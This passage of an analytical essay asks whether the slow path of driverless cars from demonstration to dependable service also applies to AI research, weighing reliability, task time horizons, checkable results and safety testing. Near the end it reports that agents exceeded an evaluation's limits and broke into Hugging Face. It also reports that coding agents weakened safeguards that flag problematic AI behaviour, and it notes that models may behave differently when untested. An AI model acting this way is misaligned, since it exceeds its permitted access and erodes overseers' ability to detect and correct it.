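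The trial also shows that testing an AI can take years even when nothing goes wrong. Researchers started recruiting women in April 2021 and had to wait two years after each screening to count the cancers it had missed. Better software could have improved the results, but it couldn't have shortened that wait, because the missed cancers took time to appear. By the time the researchers published the full results in January 2026, the AI they had tested was almost five years old.

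Hinton's forecast was therefore about right if it meant that AI would help radiologists find more cancers within ten years, but wrong if it meant that hospitals would no longer need radiologists.

### How long was the lag?

How long driverless cars took depends just as much on what one counts as a demonstration and as service. The table gives the number of years from four possible demonstrations to two possible end points.

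| Starting from | To a public driverless service in one city (2020) | To half a million rides a week in 15 cities (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Navlab's trip across the country (1995) | 25 years | 31 years |
| DARPA's Urban Challenge (2007) | 13 | 19 |
| The start of Google's project (2009) | 11 | 17 |
| The first ride with nobody at the controls (2015) | 5 | 11 |

The longest figure is six times the shortest, though both use correct dates. The lag would be longer still if the end point were a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather and without remote advice, which nobody has yet achieved. Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 total about 0.01% of what Americans drive in a single year.

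Deployment lag is the time from a convincing demonstration to dependable unsupervised use at scale. The 1995 Navlab drive is too early a starting point, because people had to work the pedals and the car couldn't have driven through a city. The Urban Challenge and the 2015 ride are better starting points, because the car did all the driving in both. The 2026 service is a reasonable end point for city streets, though not for freeways. These choices give a lag of 11 to 19 years.

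From 2007 to 2015, developers were still inventing much of what a driverless car needs. The neural networks that made cars much better at recognizing objects became practical only after 2012, and the 2007 cars did not use them. The five years from Mahan's ride to the Phoenix service, and the six years of expansion that followed, are a better measure of how long it took to make a working technology dependable and then spread it.

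## Whether the driverless-car lag applies to AI research

Driverless cars took years to go from a good demonstration to a dependable service, largely because almost every trip has to go right. Some AI research also needs agents that almost never fail, and it would face a similar delay. But researchers can use unreliable agents for much of the work, as long as they can tell the successes from the failures.

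### How errors add up in long projects

A research project has many steps, and an unnoticed mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects the mistakes, all n steps succeed with probability p^n.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
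| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that completes ten-step tasks 90% of the time will usually fail at hundred-step tasks. If it made errors a tenth as often, it could handle projects ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. They catch some of their own mistakes, and their failures cluster on particular tasks. METR runs an agent six times on each task. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at a two-hour task, it would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

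### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

METR's best-known time horizons use a success rate of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports horizons about five times shorter at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is the length of task the models complete 50% of the time, a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would put the 80% horizon at about one working day.

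Both figures are rough, because METR has few very long tasks and mostly estimates how long people would take on them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), plausible errors in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

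METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could be badly distorted by a few broken ones, but its existing curve allows a rough estimate. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), each doubling of task length divides a typical model's odds of success by about 1.8. At that rate, a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, requires tasks about 200 times shorter than a 50% success rate does. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes.

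Reliability is lower on the work that AI companies give their agents. The first two rows of the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The other rows are rough calculations made by fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates.

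| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The October figure is close to Naam's estimates for OpenAI of 12 minutes, or 16 after an adjustment. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about METR's data, had noticed a similar divergence in early 2026, although METR describes the two trends as very similar.

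If this pattern is real, agents are getting better at hard tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones, as we would expect if the comparison with driverless cars holds. But the calculation extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. And if some tasks are impossible as written, even a reliable agent could not reach a high success rate.

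### How long each nine takes

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow improvement in reliability a "march of nines". Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, going from 99% to 99.9% adds another, and each takes about the same amount of work. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy recalls a faultless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, which convinced him that the technology was almost ready. He thinks his team at Tesla then added two or three nines in five years.

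Karpathy's rule is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. An agent that makes mistakes a tenth as often can do tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate, so each additional nine of reliability corresponds to about 3.3 doublings of its time horizon. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, every nine takes the same amount of time. The comparison with driverless cars therefore depends on how long a nine takes in AI research.

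METR's 2025 comparison of different fields estimated from drivers' reports that the distance Tesla's software drove before a person had to take over doubled about every 20 months. Time horizons in coding, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. At those rates, adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate tenfold, takes about five and a half years in driving and 7 to 20 months in the other fields.

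The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between driving and the other domains. The driving data came from real roads and the rest from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work. Drivers may also have used Tesla's software only where they expected it to work, which could bias the Tesla figures. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but it hadn't published the data METR needed.

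Some gains in time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast progress on short tasks therefore doesn't show that later nines of reliability will come as quickly.

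In the interview, Patel argued that developers spent much of their time teaching cars to recognize their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar things. Language models already have much of this general understanding, so giving them a new job might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because models still have many gaps that developers have to find. But he agreed that software should spread much faster than anything physical, because companies can easily change and copy it.

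Karpathy thinks driverless cars needed so many nines of reliability because their failures can do so much harm. He argues the same is true of software that customers depend on, since one mistake could expose millions of people's personal data. But much of the code written for AI research runs in a single experiment and never reaches a customer.

### Why research can use unreliable agents

A taxi that completed 46% of its trips would be useless, but researchers highly value agents with that success rate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

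How much an unreliable agent helps depends on how long its work takes to check. If it has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, it saves an average of 1.4 hours, not counting the time spent checking. A researcher who can check the result in 15 minutes still saves more than an hour on average, but one who needs two hours would be better off doing the task alone.

Agents can also make several attempts at once. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one success. An AI company can discard the failures and keep the success, but a taxi company can't undo a crash. A failed experiment usually wastes only some computing time, and the company doesn't need a licence or the public's trust to run another.

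Most of the driverless-car lag therefore doesn't apply to small experiments with clear results. Agents that fail often can still speed up this work a great deal, so a company's research can accelerate before its agents gain several more nines of reliability.

### What an exact check can do

In mathematics, unreliable search can solve hard problems when the results are easy to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude.

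The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If an AI made one random error per million lines and nothing caught the errors, it would get a proof of that length right about once in 24 million attempts. But Lean rejects any wrong step and the AI can then try a different one, so an AI with a much higher error rate can still produce a correct proof.

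Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean can't check whether the statement it verified is the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to confirm that, but this takes far less work than reading 17 million lines.

Few results in AI research can be checked this reliably. Measuring how fast a program runs is almost as reliable, but a small test of a new training method can easily give the wrong result. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a model, of which 10 are real improvements. If 90% of the real improvements and 10% of the rest pass a test, then 9 real improvements and 99 other changes pass, so only one in twelve of the changes that pass is a real improvement.

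With ten times as many agents, the company would get ten times as many good and bad changes, so the proportion of good ones would stay the same. A better test would help much more. If it accepted only one in 10,000 bad changes, nearly every accepted change would be an improvement.

Running the original test three times would raise the proportion of real improvements to 88%, but only if the test's errors were independent. If the test used a small model and the problem appeared only in large ones, each run would give the same wrong answer.

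AI agents can struggle with a task even when its results are easy to check. Between August and mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Automated tests can check much of that code, so something else must have made it difficult for the agents.

### Where research is more like driving

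Choosing what to study is harder to check than running an experiment. A company may need months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, and it can't try every direction at once. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

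Lambert thinks agents will be good at improving one metric at a time, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together. In his experience, more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1–3% of performance. As with Karpathy's nines, the demonstration comes early and most of the work comes afterwards.

Research judgement is improving, though. METR rated the evaluations that models designed a year ago as "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff still didn't find any of the designs useful. A few tests like this can't show how long the remaining improvement will take.

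Very large experiments are also harder to repeat. A company can run a small test hundreds of times, but it may have enough chips for only one full-scale training run. If a new model combines 20 changes, each with a 95% chance of working at full scale, the chance that all of them work is only 36%. Engineers can lower the risk by testing at intermediate sizes, making fewer changes at once and saving copies of the model during training. These precautions take time or computing power, so they limit how much AI can speed up this part of the work.

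Mistakes are most serious when a company decides whether a new model is safe enough to help build the next one. A model with a hidden flaw could write bad code, weaken safety tests or pass the flaw on through the training data it produces. In August 2026, METR published findings on agents that went beyond the limits of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

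Testing AI models for rare failures involves the same statistics as testing driverless cars. To be 95% confident that a model causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, a company would need to run about three million test tasks with no seriously harmful results. Computers can run those tests much faster than cars can drive, but the result is useful only if the tests resemble real work, the testers can recognize harm, and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

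By Amdahl's law, the effect of these slow parts depends on their share of each round of improvement. Suppose a round takes six months, and AI makes everything except human decisions and safety checks ten times as fast. If the decisions and checks take one month, the new round takes 1.5 months, so progress is four times as fast. If they take three months, the new round takes 3.3 months, and progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Progress would be at least three times as fast only if the slow parts took up no more than about a quarter of the original round.

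A company can also shorten its checks, since it doesn't need a permit to use a new model in its own research. Competition could lead companies to accept more risk instead of more delay, so the difficulty of checking safety doesn't guarantee that progress will be slow.

### A jump in the laboratory and a lag in the world

An AI company can make rapid progress internally while adoption outside it is slow. Suppose a company makes three years of progress in one year, mostly by using agents for experiments that take few resources to repeat and are easy to check. Its newest models would be far ahead of those it had released, and it would use them for research within days of finishing them. Outsiders might see little of this unless the company published its internal measurements.

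The effects would spread unevenly. Mathematicians could use the new models almost immediately because a computer can check the proofs, and so could programmers wherever they have good automatic tests. A robotaxi company might get much better software but would still have to show that it worked on real roads.

Faster AI progress would widen the gap that already exists in medicine between the AI systems tested in trials and the newest ones. When the Swedish breast-screening trial published its full results, the AI it had tested was almost five years old. If AI progressed three times as fast, a trial of the same length would report on a system that had missed about 15 years of progress at the earlier pace. Hospitals would have to choose between an old system with good evidence and a much more capable one with hardly any.

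Slow adoption would therefore be poor evidence that no jump had happened. It would also give little protection against some kinds of misuse, and criminals could benefit from a jump years before hospitals did. Someone looking for a security flaw can let an AI fail hundreds of times, can quickly check whether an attack works, and doesn't need a regulator's permission or a customer's trust.
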